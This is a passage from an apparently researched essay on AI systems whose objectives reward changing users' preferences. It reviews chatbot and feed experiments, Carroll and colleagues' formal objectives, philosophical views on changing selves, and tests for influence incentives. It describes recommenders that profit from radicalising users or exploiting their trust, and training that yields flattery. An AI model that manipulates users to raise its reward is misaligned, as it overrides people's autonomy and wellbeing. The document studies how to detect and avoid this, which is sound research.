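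Repeated exposure can also push two responses in opposite directions. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 UK adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to produce five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm and eager for a relationship. They wanted to separate liking (how pleasant the conversations were) from wanting (the urge to have more of them).

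In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the advantage had shrunk to 4 points. Sadness when conversations ended rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster for the relationship-seeking ones. Much of this rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose access. At the end, people who had used the relationship-seeking versions were 6 points more interested in future AI companionship.

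A law with a single variable can't reproduce liking that falls while wanting rises, so a model of a companion chatbot needs at least two variables, with different rates. The modelled effect also can't always increase with the strength of the input, because the moderately warm version produced the most attachment, more than the warmest.

Kirk and colleagues also gave 1,506 other people a single session, which had no detectable effect on their interest in AI companionship a month later. The difference from the daily users could mean that the effect requires repetition. It could also mean that the effect fades, because the daily users answered right after a month of sessions, while the others had gone a month without one.

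People who report on a questionnaire that they want something more may not use it more. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), one group used a companion chatbot and the other played word games. Four weeks after the study, 65 people from each group answered a follow-up survey. Six were still using the chatbot, while 26 were still playing the games.

### What the experiments measured

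The models are meant to describe preferences and values, but these experiments mostly measured opinions on policy, beliefs about facts, feelings towards groups, moods and usage. If a model separates beliefs from preferences, as Kanwal and Tran's does, much of this evidence may concern the wrong variable.

Persuasive chatbots seem to work largely by changing beliefs. In Hackenburg and colleagues' first two studies, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation explained 89% of the variation in average persuasiveness across the human and AI conditions. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasiveness less well. This looks more like people updating their beliefs on what they heard, true or not, than people coming to care about different things.

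In Velez and colleagues' social media pilot, answers to the five questions also changed by different amounts. The one-sided chatbot reduced agreement that scientists consider social media harmful by 0.19 SD at first, and the reduction was still about 0.1 SD eight weeks later. Support for banning under-16s from social media, which is closer to a preference, barely changed at any point. Averaging the five answers into one x would hide both the lasting change in belief and the near absence of change in what people wanted done.

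Deeper layers of preference have changed even less. The X algorithm shifted opinions on current issues but did not change party identification. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that political identities may take much longer to shift than an experiment of several weeks allows. Kanwal and Tran cite research that links people's core values to the conditions of their early lives, and changes in society to new generations replacing old ones. If so, a trial of a few weeks cannot estimate how fast values change. Kirk and colleagues' measures of wanting come closest to matching one of Kanwal and Tran's layers, because participants are asked directly about an urge.

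### Two readings of short null results

*Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023) reports three experiments with 7,851 people in total on a video site built to resemble YouTube. After each video, the site recommended either a balanced mix or mostly videos from the same political side as the last one. The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but had little effect on their views of gun control or the minimum wage. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reached the same conclusion from four experiments with nearly 9,000 people.

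The result could mean that recommendations have little influence on opinions, or that the exposure was too brief to show an effect. Participants watched for an average of 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. Liu and colleagues say their design does not address long-term exposure or especially susceptible groups.

A null result from one session does not rule out a much larger effect from repeated sessions. An experiment with 2,600 people in two equal groups has a margin of error of about 0.08 SD, so it would almost certainly miss an effect of 0.01 SD. Suppose someone has such a session every day and the effects add up. If each effect fades by 2.5% a day, the total levels off at 0.4 SD, more than the effect of Velez and colleagues' open conversation. If each fades by 10% a day, the total levels off at 0.1 SD, and the null result is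 compatible with either total.

Laws with a tipping point, such as Becker and Murphy's, further support the brief-exposure reading, because under them a trial that ends too early shows no lasting effect. The large experiments on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election found that changes such as a chronological feed had no effect on political attitudes, but they mostly removed features for people who had already used the platforms for years. If X is a guide, removing features is the wrong way to look for an effect. *Opinion Dynamics* adds that Meta had special measures against misinformation at the time, so the ordinary feed may have been milder than usual.

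I think the evidence now favours the view that feed ranking has a weak influence on the average user's political opinions, because the experiments that ran for months also found small effects. The X result is the main exception, though its effect of 0.12 SD is still modest. The experiments on companion chatbots, and those on identities and values, are too short to distinguish between the two readings.

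### A test that could reject a law

A law with adjustable rates can fit almost any single experiment, so a serious test should estimate the rates in one experiment and use them to predict the results of another. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) follows this pattern for a model of ranking, with one experiment to test the model's assumptions about behaviour and a second to test its predictions about polarisation.

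In the reader example, the first experiment would give people at position 0 one article at position 1, give a control group a neutral article, and survey both groups for twelve weeks. Suppose the article moves people to 0.10 and the effect then shrinks by about 16% a week. Several laws fit this result. The researchers would publish each law's predictions for new participants who read one such article a week for four weeks, then run that second experiment.

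| Law | After one article | After four weekly articles | One year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed anchor | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Anchor moves 2.6% of the way to the reader each week | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| Only the first article has an effect | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Jumps between 0 and 1 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.00 |

If positions have a standard deviation of 0.5, groups of 1,000 give a margin of error of about 0.04. That is easily small enough to tell 0.28 from 0.06, and just small enough to tell 0.05 from 0.00 after a year. The researchers would need individual answers to distinguish the jump law from the fixed anchor, because under the jump law 28% of people are at 1 and the rest are at 0 after four articles.

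The existing experiments suggest some further precautions. The researchers should record which accounts participants follow, so that they can distinguish changes in the feed from changes in the participants themselves. They should ask about beliefs separately and have people rate the same set of articles each time. Because answering questions can change opinions, some participants should take only the final survey. Another group should consist of people who initially disagree with the articles, to test for repulsion, where reading an opposing view moves people further from it.

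The fixed-anchor law would fail if the four-article group finished well outside the range 0.24 to 0.32, after allowing for error in the rates from the first experiment. It would also fail if a clear effect remained a year later, as Hackenburg and colleagues' ten-month results suggest it might.

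## Choosing which of a person's changing evaluations to serve

Even if the designers of the reading app know exactly how each article moves the reader, they still have to decide which version of the reader's enjoyment to maximise. A reader at 0 would like every future article to be at 0, including those they will read after their views have shifted, but once at 0.5 they would like every article to be at 0.5. An article at 0.25 scores −0.0625 with both versions of the reader, and neither would choose it.

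### When a person's possible selves disagree

Carroll and colleagues call this problem normative ambiguity. They first use one evaluative state θ to rate every step of the interaction, including steps at which the person is in another state. A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it maximises the expected total of these ratings. A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal with respect to every θ the person could reach. If such a policy exists, it is the obvious one to use.

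The main example is a man called Bob, whose AI system can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. At the next step, Bob is a conspiracy theorist ("influenced Bob") if the system showed them and his natural self if it did nothing. Natural Bob rates a step of inaction at 10 and a step of conspiracy content at −100. Influenced Bob rates conspiracy content at 100 and inaction at −100. Natural Bob also wants no conspiracy theories even if he comes to believe them, and influenced Bob wants them even if he stops believing.

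The table gives the totals over three steps for a Bob who starts as his natural self.

| Policy | Rated by natural Bob | Rated by influenced Bob | Rated by Bob as he is at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never show conspiracies | 30 | −300 | 30 |
| Always show conspiracies | −300 | 300 | 100 |

The first two columns of ratings make the example ambiguous, because each Bob's favourite policy is the other's least favourite. In the last column, always showing conspiracies scores −100 at the first step and 100 at each later one. Inaction therefore scores higher over two steps, by 20 to 0, but showing conspiracies scores higher over three steps, by 100 to 30, and over 30 steps, by 2,800 to 300. The next section discusses how the horizon affects such incentives.

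### Eight ways to choose

A designer can resolve the ambiguity by choosing an objective that specifies which evaluative state to use when rating each step. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives on several examples, including one adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In it, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy, but he never gets started. His AI assistant could motivate him, but once he lives as a poet, he dislikes it and rates each step at −10.

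In the next table, rₜ(θ) is the rating that a person in state θ gives to step t, and Σ adds up the ratings over all H steps. θₜ is the person's state at step t, θ₀ is their initial state, and θ_H is their state after the last step. When outcomes are random, the policy maximises the expected value. Bob starts as his natural self, Derek starts ambitious, and the interaction lasts at least three steps.

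| Objective | What the policy maximises | Best policy for Bob | Best policy for Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Σ rₜ(θₜ) | Always show conspiracies | Never encourage |
| Final | Σ rₜ(θ_H) | Always show conspiracies | Encourage until the last step, then stop |
| Initial | Σ rₜ(θ₀) | Never show them | Always encourage |
| Natural-shifts | Σ of the average rₜ(θ), weighting each θ by its probability at step t under inaction | Never show them | Always encourage |
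| Constrained real-time | Σ rₜ(θₜ), using only policies under which θ develops as it would under inaction | Never show them | Never encourage |
| Myopic | rₜ(θₜ) for the present step only | Never show them | Always encourage |
| Privileged | Σ rₜ(θ*) for one chosen state θ* | Depends on θ* | Depends on θ* |
| Pareto-unambiguous desirability (ParetoUD) | No single sum; every reachable θ must rate the policy at least as highly as inaction | Never show them | Never encourage |

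Real-time reward scores each moment by the person's evaluation at that moment. Recommender systems that plan ahead usually work this way, because they count clicks as they happen. This objective protects Derek, because his unhappy days as a poet count against the plan. But optimizing it also turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist against his initial wishes.

Final reward uses the person's evaluation at the end of the interaction, on the grounds that people's judgements tend to improve with time. This ignores the possibility that the AI shaped the later judgement. Even in a one-step interaction, showing Bob conspiracy theories scores 100 and doing nothing scores 10, because only his evaluation afterwards counts. In Derek's case, the highest-scoring policy makes him a poet and then stops encouraging him just before the end, so that he is ambitious when he looks back and approves of a period he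 hated at the time.

Carroll and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training chatbots, resembles final reward. Annotators judge a response after reading all of it, so it can earn a good score by winning them over as they read. This would help explain why this training can produce flattery. The comparison requires treating each word as a separate step. If each response is one step instead, the training looks more like myopic reward.

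Initial reward is meant to remove the incentive to change people, since the new ratings would not count. It protects natural Bob, but if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI starts, the best policy under this objective keeps him one and converts him again if he recovers. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. In their version of Overcooked, a robot with this objective would stop a person who likes only plates from picking up an onion, because delivering it would give them a taste for onions. A therapy chatbot could likewise keep encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought that a client endorsed at the first session.

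The reasoning behind initial reward also fails in the opposite direction, when the outcome a person wants now will change them. Ambitious Derek rates life as a poet highly, so the AI pushes him into it and keeps him there, although he rates each step at −10. Carroll and colleagues point out that the best policy under initial reward would stay the same however low that number was.

Natural-shifts reward uses the ratings the person would have given without the AI's influence. If a teenager uses an app for five years, the later years are scored using the ratings of the adult they would have become without it. This allows for growing up, but it doesn't reward the AI for helping someone develop better judgement than they would have developed alone. It also fails Derek, who would have kept his ambition if nobody had encouraged him.

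A stricter approach is to rule out influence altogether. Carroll and colleagues propose constrained real-time reward, which maximises real-time reward using only policies that let the person's evaluations develop as they would if the AI did nothing. This protects both Bob and Derek, but the AI may be unable to do anything useful. In most of their examples, inaction is the only option left. The constraint would also defeat the purpose of a therapy chatbot, which people use because they want to change.

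Myopic reward counts only the present step, so the AI cannot benefit from future ratings. This protects Bob if he has not yet been influenced, but if he has, the AI will keep feeding him conspiracy theories. The calculation also leaves out Derek's later unhappiness. A myopic system can't carry out long-term plans either, such as teaching someone a language.

With privileged reward, the designer picks one evaluative state θ* and always uses its ratings. There is little wrong with this if θ* is the right standard, but somebody has to identify it. Natural Bob seems a good choice and influenced Bob a bad one. For Derek, choosing the ambitious state leads the AI to make him a poet, so favouring one state does not guarantee that the person will stay in it. Some philosophers and AI researchers would instead use an idealised state, such as that of a person who knew more and thought faster. Nobody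 can reach such a state, so the designer cannot ask a person in it for a rating.

The other objective Carroll and colleagues propose is ParetoUD. They call a policy unambiguously desirable if its expected total is at least as high as inaction's under every reachable state's ratings. The designer then picks a Pareto-efficient policy from this group, meaning that no other policy in the group scores higher by one state's ratings without scoring lower by another's. In their example of a success, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which is better, but they agree with the present Taylor that staying stuck is worst, so the AI may encourage either career.

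Cases like Taylor's may be rare. Natural Bob gives inaction the highest possible score, so no other policy can pass. Kanwal and Tran object that ParetoUD would in practice often recommend doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues accept that the criterion is very conservative and suggest that if only inaction passes, developers should ask whether to build the system at all.

Another problem with consulting every reachable state is that it gives a veto to versions of the person who would exist only if the AI created them. An AI that could improve natural Bob's life in some ordinary way would need influenced Bob's approval, even if nobody intended to show Bob a conspiracy theory.

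### Why the mathematics does not choose

A designer who includes θ in the state must still choose which evaluation to serve, because each step begins with one evaluative state, θₜ, and ends with another, θₜ₊₁. If the reward function uses θₜ to rate the step, as seems most natural, the designer has chosen real-time reward. If the designer leaves open which state to use, the enlarged model does not determine what the AI should do.

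Carroll and colleagues prove that any rule for scoring trajectories has an equivalent ordinary MDP, but this does not settle which rule to use either. In Bob's three-step example, real-time reward produces an MDP in which always showing conspiracies scores 100 and never showing them scores 30. With initial reward, always showing them scores −300 and never showing them still scores 30. Both MDPs are valid and built from the same facts about Bob, but they have opposite solutions.

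Once someone has chosen an objective, the theorem allows standard algorithms to search for a good policy. It doesn't directly cover constrained real-time reward or ParetoUD, which compare a whole policy with inaction and so need more than a score for each trajectory.

Another example suggests the right choice may depend on facts the model leaves out. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI personal trainer can either nudge her to exercise or do nothing. A nudge makes her energised at the next step, while inaction leaves her tired. When tired, she rates inaction at 10 and a nudge at −100. When energised, she rates a nudge at 100 and inaction at −100, and thinks the AI should nudge her even when she is tired and doesn't want it.

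Diana's ratings and law of change are the same as Bob's, with different labels. Yet many people who would protect natural Bob from conspiracies would want the trainer to nudge Diana. If both intuitions are right, no general rule based only on the ratings and the law of change can give the right answer in both cases. Carroll and colleagues add that the intuition about Diana is disputable, since nudging someone who has asked to be left alone can be paternalistic.

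Using better measurements to make the model more complete would not help much in Diana's case. Tired Diana probably minds a nudge much less than natural Bob minds becoming a conspiracy theorist, so suppose her −100 became −5. Under initial reward, the AI would still leave her alone, because 10 is more than −5. Under real-time reward, it would still nudge her over any long interaction, just as it would still influence Bob.

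Adding variables to the model is more promising. Bob comes to believe false things, whereas Diana gets some exercise, and a model with a separate variable for beliefs, such as Kanwal and Tran's, can distinguish the two cases. The designer must then decide that false beliefs make Bob's later ratings less trustworthy, which is a judgement about acceptable ways to change someone. Carroll and colleagues doubt that designers could model every relevant fact of this kind for an open-ended product such as a social media feed. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people help each other in acceptable ways without a general theory of whose wishes count.

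### Parfit on desires that a person no longer has

Philosophers discussed these problems long before anyone applied them to AI, usually as questions about what a person should choose for themselves. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit considers someone who in youth wanted above all to be a poet and no longer does. Nobody needs to satisfy a desire for lunch once the hunger has gone, but the young person wanted to write poems whether or not the desire lasted. Even so, most of us doubt that the older person now has a reason to write them.

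This is awkward for anyone who thinks a rational person should care equally about all parts of their life. If the timing of a desire makes no difference, the old desire should still count. Parfit calls that outlook the self-interest theory and contrasts it with a "present-aim" theory, on which people should act on the aims they have now.

Carroll and colleagues compare the present-aim theory to initial reward, but the two match well only at the beginning. After a year, an AI with a fixed initial objective may be serving desires the person no longer has. An AI that replans at every step and rates the whole future by the person's present state is a closer match. It would leave Bob alone if he recovered from his conspiracy theories. But it might put Derek through a repeating cycle, encouraging him while he was ambitious, stopping once he was an unhappy poet, and starting again if his ambition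 returned.

Parfit also doubted that anyone can evaluate a life from no particular time, because people always evaluate their lives from some point within them. The same difficulty affects an AI's designer, even though the AI does not live Bob's life, because the designer has to get the ratings from Bob, who gives them at particular times.

### Rating a life while leading it

Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, considers a person deciding whether to marry. If they marry, they will prefer being unmarried, and if they stay unmarried, they will prefer being married. To use invented numbers, they would rate marriage at 4 and single life at 6 if they married, but marriage at 8 and single life at 3 if they stayed single.

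Bykvist argues that a prudent choice should consider only how you would feel about a life while living it, and ignore the opinion you would hold of it from outside. This removes the 6 and the 8, leaving 4 for marriage and 3 for single life, so the person should marry. They will still have regrets, but on this view they will be regretting a life they would have liked even less.

This principle supports real-time reward. It explains why Derek's dream of being a poet should not commit him to years of work he hates. Its defenders could also apply it to Bob. If the ratings are correct, natural Bob suffers one bad step, and influenced Bob then enjoys all the others. Refusing to influence Bob on natural Bob's behalf lets his opinion of a life he isn't leading outweigh the experience of the man who would lead it. If we find this result appalling, it may be because we don't believe the ratings, since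 a conspiracy theorist who was frightened and cut off from his friends would not rate his days at 100.

The defence is serious, but it assumes that ratings from different times can be added and share a common scale. Parfit and the philosopher James Griffin both questioned whether a person's well-being over a life is a simple sum. Carroll and colleagues accept addition, which their own objectives also use, and focus on the scale. Real-time reward compares influenced Bob's 100 with natural Bob's −100, which is justified only if someone can show that the two numbers measure the same thing.

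Choices alone cannot establish how a person's ratings in one state compare with their ratings in another. In the Boltzmann model, choices depend only on the differences between ratings within the same state. If we subtract 200 from both of influenced Bob's ratings, inaction falls to −300 and conspiracies to −100, but he makes the same choices. The three-step total for always showing conspiracies, however, drops from 100 to −300, and inaction becomes the best policy. The designer could not work out which set of ratings to use from any number of clicks. Asking Bob how satisfied he is would help only if he used the answer scale the same way before and after his conversion.

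This matters less for some other objectives. Initial reward uses a single state, so adding a constant to its ratings raises the score of every policy equally. ParetoUD never compares one state's ratings with another's. But final reward has the same weakness as real-time reward, because the AI's actions determine which state's ratings count.

Carroll and colleagues also construct a case in which maximising real-time reward requires influencing a person who always prefers inaction. The person rates inaction at 5 and influence at 0 in the first state, and inaction at 25 and influence at 20 in the second. Influence puts them in the second state, and inaction returns them to the first. Over three steps starting in the first state, constant inaction gives a total reward of 15, while influencing the person twice and then stopping gives 0 + 20 + 25 = 45.

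A defender of real-time reward can answer that the person is much better off in the second state, which justifies some unwanted influence. Carroll and colleagues reply that the AI should respect the person's autonomy when all of their selves agree. I find the defender's answer reasonable if the ratings are comparable. But the whole advantage comes from the extra 20 points in the second state, and we cannot infer that kind of difference from the person's choices.

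Letting each self adjust its ratings to reflect how strongly it feels would not help. Natural Bob could lower his rating for conspiracies until real-time reward favoured inaction. Influenced Bob could then raise his own rating until real-time reward favoured conspiracies again, and neither would have a reason to stop.

Even if we could solve the problem of scale, Bykvist's principle would need care when an AI is choosing for someone else, because it concerns what is prudent for the person making the choice. Carroll and colleagues note that relying on future selves in this way assumes that we can trust their judgement, which is doubtful if someone has manipulated them. In a later paper, *Can unstable preferences provide a stable standard of well-being?* (2010), Bykvist raises a deeper problem. Suppose that a person's well-being depends on what they desire, and that people are also required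 to prefer whichever option would make them better off. These two claims may be inconsistent. With the invented numbers, for example, marriage comes out as better for a person who, once married, would prefer to be single.

### Giving every self a weight

Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), does not pick a single self. He considers choices such as whether to adopt a child, where a person's present values may favour staying childless and their future values as a parent may favour adopting. Pettigrew treats the person as a collective made up of past, present and future selves with different values. The person should choose by a weighted average of these selves' utilities:

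U(o) = w₁u₁(o) + w₂u₂(o) + …

where o is an outcome, uᵢ(o) is its value to self i, and the weights w add up to 1. The University of Bristol's description of his project compares this to combining the judgements of many climate scientists into one estimate of future sea level.

Suppose we give natural Bob's evaluations weight w and influenced Bob's weight 1 − w. Inaction then scores 10w − 100(1 − w) per step, and showing Bob conspiracies scores −100w + 100(1 − w). The two scores are equal when w is about 0.65, so the AI should leave Bob alone if w is higher and show him conspiracies if w is lower, which includes the case of equal weights.

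Because the weights are fixed, adding a constant to all of one self's ratings doesn't affect which option is chosen, but changing their scale can. If influenced Bob's ratings were 200 and −200, natural Bob would need about 78% of the weight for his preferred option to be chosen.

Averaging also leaves the weights unspecified, and much of Pettigrew's project concerns how to set them. An AI system makes this harder because its actions determine which selves will exist. If each self's weight depended on how long it lasted, an AI could increase influenced Bob's weight by keeping him influenced. A designer could avoid this by setting the weights in advance, perhaps giving no weight to selves that only manipulation could produce, but identifying those selves would require a separate account of manipulation.

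Carroll and colleagues think Pettigrew's theory is a significant step forward, but they raise two difficulties. First, if a person sets new weights at every decision, even sensible weights can lead to inconsistent plans. Second, they doubt that weights and utilities are really separate. Natural Bob's rating of −100 may already include his view that a happy conspiracy theorist's opinion should not count for much, in which case giving influenced Bob a low weight would count that view twice. Other philosophers, including Edna Ullmann-Margalit, L. A. Paul and Agnes Callard, are more pessimistic and have questioned whether choices that change the self can have any rational basis.

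Pettigrew averages the selves' utilities but uses only the person's current beliefs, an approach that would be useful in a control model. For Bob, this would mean predicting each policy's results with the beliefs he has before seeing the conspiracy theories, while still giving some weight to what he would value after being influenced. A DR-MDP cannot do this if θ mixes beliefs and values. If Bob rates conspiracy content highly only because he thinks it is true, most of his enthusiasm might disappear once the model separated his beliefs from his values.

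### True well-being as the target

Kanwal and Tran propose that the AI should improve the person's "true experienced well-being" over the whole trajectory, written R*(τ), which includes both the person's satisfaction and objective aspects of a good life. R* scores a trajectory and is not one of the person's evaluative states, but in practice it works as a privileged objective because its standard stays the same when the person changes. For example, if conspiracy theories are bad for Bob, they remain bad for him after he comes to enjoy them.

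This gives sensible answers for Bob, Derek and Diana, provided we already know what is good for each of them. Kanwal and Tran accept that nobody can observe R* directly, so the AI has to estimate it from the person's behaviour, feedback and language, all of which the AI's own actions affect. If influenced Bob clicks eagerly and reports that he has never been happier, the estimate may go up whether or not R* does.

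Kanwal and Tran therefore add constraints on how the AI may change people while it pursues the estimate. One requires that the person, by the end, not be too dissatisfied with what happened. This alone would not protect Bob, because by the end he approves of having seen the conspiracy theories.

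## Finding out whether the objective rewards changing the person

Once the designers of the reading app have chosen an objective, they can check whether maximising it involves changing the reader. In the original example it doesn't. Enjoyment is −(u − x)², so an app that shows a reader at 0 only articles at 0 gets the highest possible score and leaves the reader at 0.

Adding a small term to the objective changes this. Suppose articles nearer to 1 get more clicks from everyone, perhaps because they are angrier, and the app maximises −(u − x)² + 0.5u. The best article for today is 0.25 above the reader's current position. An anchored reader who gets the best article for that day, every day, drifts from 0 to 0.25 and stays there. An app that plans far ahead scores higher by always showing articles at 1, which hold the reader at 0.5, the furthest its articles can push them.

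### Influence and influence incentives

Carroll and colleagues measure influence against a baseline policy of inaction, π_noop. Let ξ^θ be the sequence of a person's evaluative states, θ₀, θ₁, θ₂ and so on. Because chance plays a part, each policy π gives a probability distribution over such sequences, P(ξ^θ | π). A policy influences the person if

P(ξ^θ | π) ≠ P(ξ^θ | π_noop)

An objective has an influence incentive if this is true of every policy that is optimal for it.

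The definition compares whole distributions because averages can hide influence. An app that moves half its readers to 0.45 and the other half to −0.45 leaves the average at 0. The definition also requires every optimal policy to influence people, so an objective with even one optimal policy that doesn't influence them has no influence incentive. A learning algorithm might still find another optimal policy that does.

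Carroll and colleagues end the sequence at the state in which the system takes its last action, so their formula misses any change that this action causes. Adding one more state fixes this. The baseline also requires deciding what counts as inaction, because a feed has to show something. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as inaction and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary.

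### Side effects and intentions

The app that considers only today's score gains nothing from what the reader will prefer tomorrow. It still changes the reader's preferences, because the article that scores best today happens to shift them. Under the definition above, this side effect counts as an influence incentive.

Carroll and colleagues deliberately count side effects in their definition of an influence incentive. In their extreme example, the objective rewards only the randomness of the system's behaviour, but it still has an influence incentive if random behaviour happens to change people's evaluations. Other researchers have tended to treat accidental effects as more innocuous than effects that raise the score. Carroll and colleagues argue that treating them this way is unsafe in many real settings, including recommender systems.

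The distinction still helps predict what happens as systems improve. If changing the reader's preferences raises the score, a better optimiser will probably do more of it, as the far-sighted app does. If the change is only a side effect, there is no such reason to expect it to grow.

An influence incentive is a property of the objective and the person's law of change, so we can establish it without knowing how the system reasons. It also differs from an intention, because a system may fail to find the policy that the objective favours, or may try to persuade people when nothing in the objective rewards persuasion.

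### What a longer horizon changes

Researchers have disagreed about whether short or long horizons are safer. Carroll and colleagues explain the disagreement by separating three effects of a longer horizon: more kinds of influence become possible, slow influence has time to increase reward, and delayed downsides start to count.

One of their constructed examples shows all three. At the start, a system commits either to influencing a person at every step or to leaving them alone. The reward for leaving them alone is 1 per step. The reward for influencing them is −10 at each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on. The person's evaluations change only after the second step.

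| Horizon | Total from influencing | Total from leaving alone | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 | 1 | Leave alone |
| 2 | −20 | 2 | Leave alone |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | Leave alone |
| 6 | 10 | 6 | Influence |
| 15 | 19 | 15 | Influence |
| 16 | 15 | 16 | Leave alone |

With a horizon of one step, the system cannot change the person. With two to five steps it can, but there is too little time to recover the initial loss of reward. Influence increases total reward with six to fifteen steps, and beyond that, falling rewards make it a bad choice again. Showing Bob conspiracy theories fits the middle part of this pattern, because it brings a gain only from the third step.

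Clickbait is the standard example of delayed harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trusting reader gives ordinary news a score of 5 and clickbait 8. One piece of clickbait permanently destroys the reader's trust, after which news scores 1 and clickbait 0. An app with a one-day horizon shows clickbait. Over two days, clickbait followed by news scores 9, while news followed by clickbait scores 13, so an app with a two-day horizon shows news first and clickbait on the second day.

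Over any longer fixed period, the best plan is to show news until the last day and clickbait on that day, because the loss of trust comes after the period ends. An app that makes a new two-day plan every morning never shows clickbait, because each plan puts it off until the next day. Designers therefore need to know whether a horizon is the length of the whole interaction or how far ahead the system plans each time.

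Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons. But a longer horizon could also make it worthwhile to build up an addictive habit, which takes too long to produce reward under a short one. They also construct a case in which influencing the person is optimal for odd horizons but not for even ones. Influence earns a reward of 1 per step, while leaving the person alone earns almost nothing at first and then 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on. Real products are unlikely to behave like this, but the case shows that testing a short and a long horizon does not establish whether influence is optimal at the horizons in between.

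### When influence must eventually pay

Carroll and colleagues also prove that, under some conditions, a long enough horizon always creates an influence incentive. Their theorem covers real-time reward, which scores each step by the person's evaluation at that step. It assumes that the person has only two evaluative states, the original θ₀ and the influenced θ₁. The person moves to θ₁ only if the system takes a particular action in a particular world state that it can reach, and never moves back. The theorem also assumes that there are finitely many world states and actions, and that nothing happens by chance.

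Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the average reward per step that policy π earns in the long run, starting from world state s and evaluative state θ. Let s₀ be the starting world state and s₁ the world state just after the influence. The theorem says that if some policy π satisfies

r̄(π, s₁, θ₁) − max r̄(π₀, s₀, θ₀) > ε

for a positive number ε, where the maximum is over all policies π₀ that never influence the person, then real-time reward has an influence incentive for a sufficiently long horizon. In words, if an influenced person can yield more reward per step than the same person ever would uninfluenced, a system that plans far enough ahead will influence them.

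The proof works because influence causes a one-time loss but a continuing gain. Suppose an app loses 30 clicks by influencing a reader and then gains an extra half a click per day. The app recovers the loss after 60 days and gets further ahead each day after that. Since the process is finite and has no randomness, each policy eventually repeats a cycle, so its long-run average exists. There are also only finitely many policies to beat, so some horizon is long enough for the influencing policy to beat them all.

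Irreversibility matters a lot here because it means the system never has to give up reward to keep the person influenced. Neither Bob nor the anchored reader meets this condition, since both return to their original state when the system does nothing. Influence still increases total reward in both cases, but only because keeping them influenced loses less reward than it gains. If people drifted back quickly and disliked the content that kept them influenced, influence might never increase total reward.

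The theorem compares rewards from two evaluative states, whose ratings may not share a scale. But an app that counts clicks puts both states on one scale, so it has the incentive to change the reader whether or not clicks measure anything good for them.

### Tracing the path from action to reward

A designer can often spot an influence incentive without any numbers. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) does this with causal influence diagrams, which show a system's decision, the quantities in its objective and the other relevant variables. An arrow from one item to another means the first directly affects the second.

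In their recommender example, the system chooses posts, the posts affect the user's opinions, and both posts and opinions affect clicks. One path therefore runs from the decision through the user's opinions to the reward. Everitt and colleagues say that there is an "instrumental control incentive" on a variable X if controlling X is useful to the system as a means. To test for one, take an optimal policy and leave everything as it is except X, which is set to the value it would have had under another decision d. There is an incentive if, for some d and for every optimal policy,

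E[U_{X_d}] ≠ E[U]

where E[U] is the expected reward under the policy and E[U_{X_d}] is the expected reward after this one change. For example, suppose a political post gets clicks from 60% of users. If only 50% would click on the same post with the opinions they would have had after an apolitical one, the change of opinion is contributing to the reward.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when it contains a directed path from the decision through X to the reward. Without such a path, no choice of numbers can produce the incentive. A path means only that some choice of numbers would produce it, so the designer still has to check whether the real numbers do.

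If the app counts only today's score, today's article affects the reader's position tomorrow, but no arrow leads from that position to today's score. The diagram correctly shows that the reader's drift is a side effect. With a two-day horizon, the app also counts tomorrow's score, so a path runs from today's article through tomorrow's position to a score that counts.

Carroll and colleagues describe their own definition as the broader one. It does include side effects that the diagrams exclude, but it misses some incentives to keep a person's state unchanged. The app that replans every morning never shows clickbait, so it leaves the reader's trust exactly as the baseline of ordinary news would and has no influence incentive. Yet trust lies on the path to its reward, and it would lose reward if trust fell, so it has an instrumental control incentive to keep trust where it is. A designer who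 wants to catch both drift and deliberate preservation needs both tests.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge other limits of the diagrams. The designer has to know which arrows to draw, though many follow from the design of the system. The diagrams also don't show how strong an incentive is, and they are poorly suited to causal relationships that change over time.

### Incentives that training hides or reveals

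A learning algorithm may never act on an incentive in its objective. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call such an incentive "hidden" in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. An incentive is "revealed" if the system would learn to act on it given enough capacity and training. They showed that changing the training procedure can reveal a hidden incentive even if the objective stays the same.

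In one test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting raises its reward by half a point now and lowers it by a full point at the next step. An agent that learns only from its present reward should therefore defect, and ordinary learning algorithms almost always produced agents that defected.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many agents cooperated with their future selves, especially in large populations with frequent replacement. Each agent still learned only from its present reward, but the replacement step favoured agents that were benefiting from their own earlier cooperation. Even without this step, Q-learning, a simple algorithm that estimates the value of each action, cooperated 80–90% of the time in three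 of five runs. Its cooperative moves tended to follow other cooperative moves, which made cooperation look more rewarding than it was.

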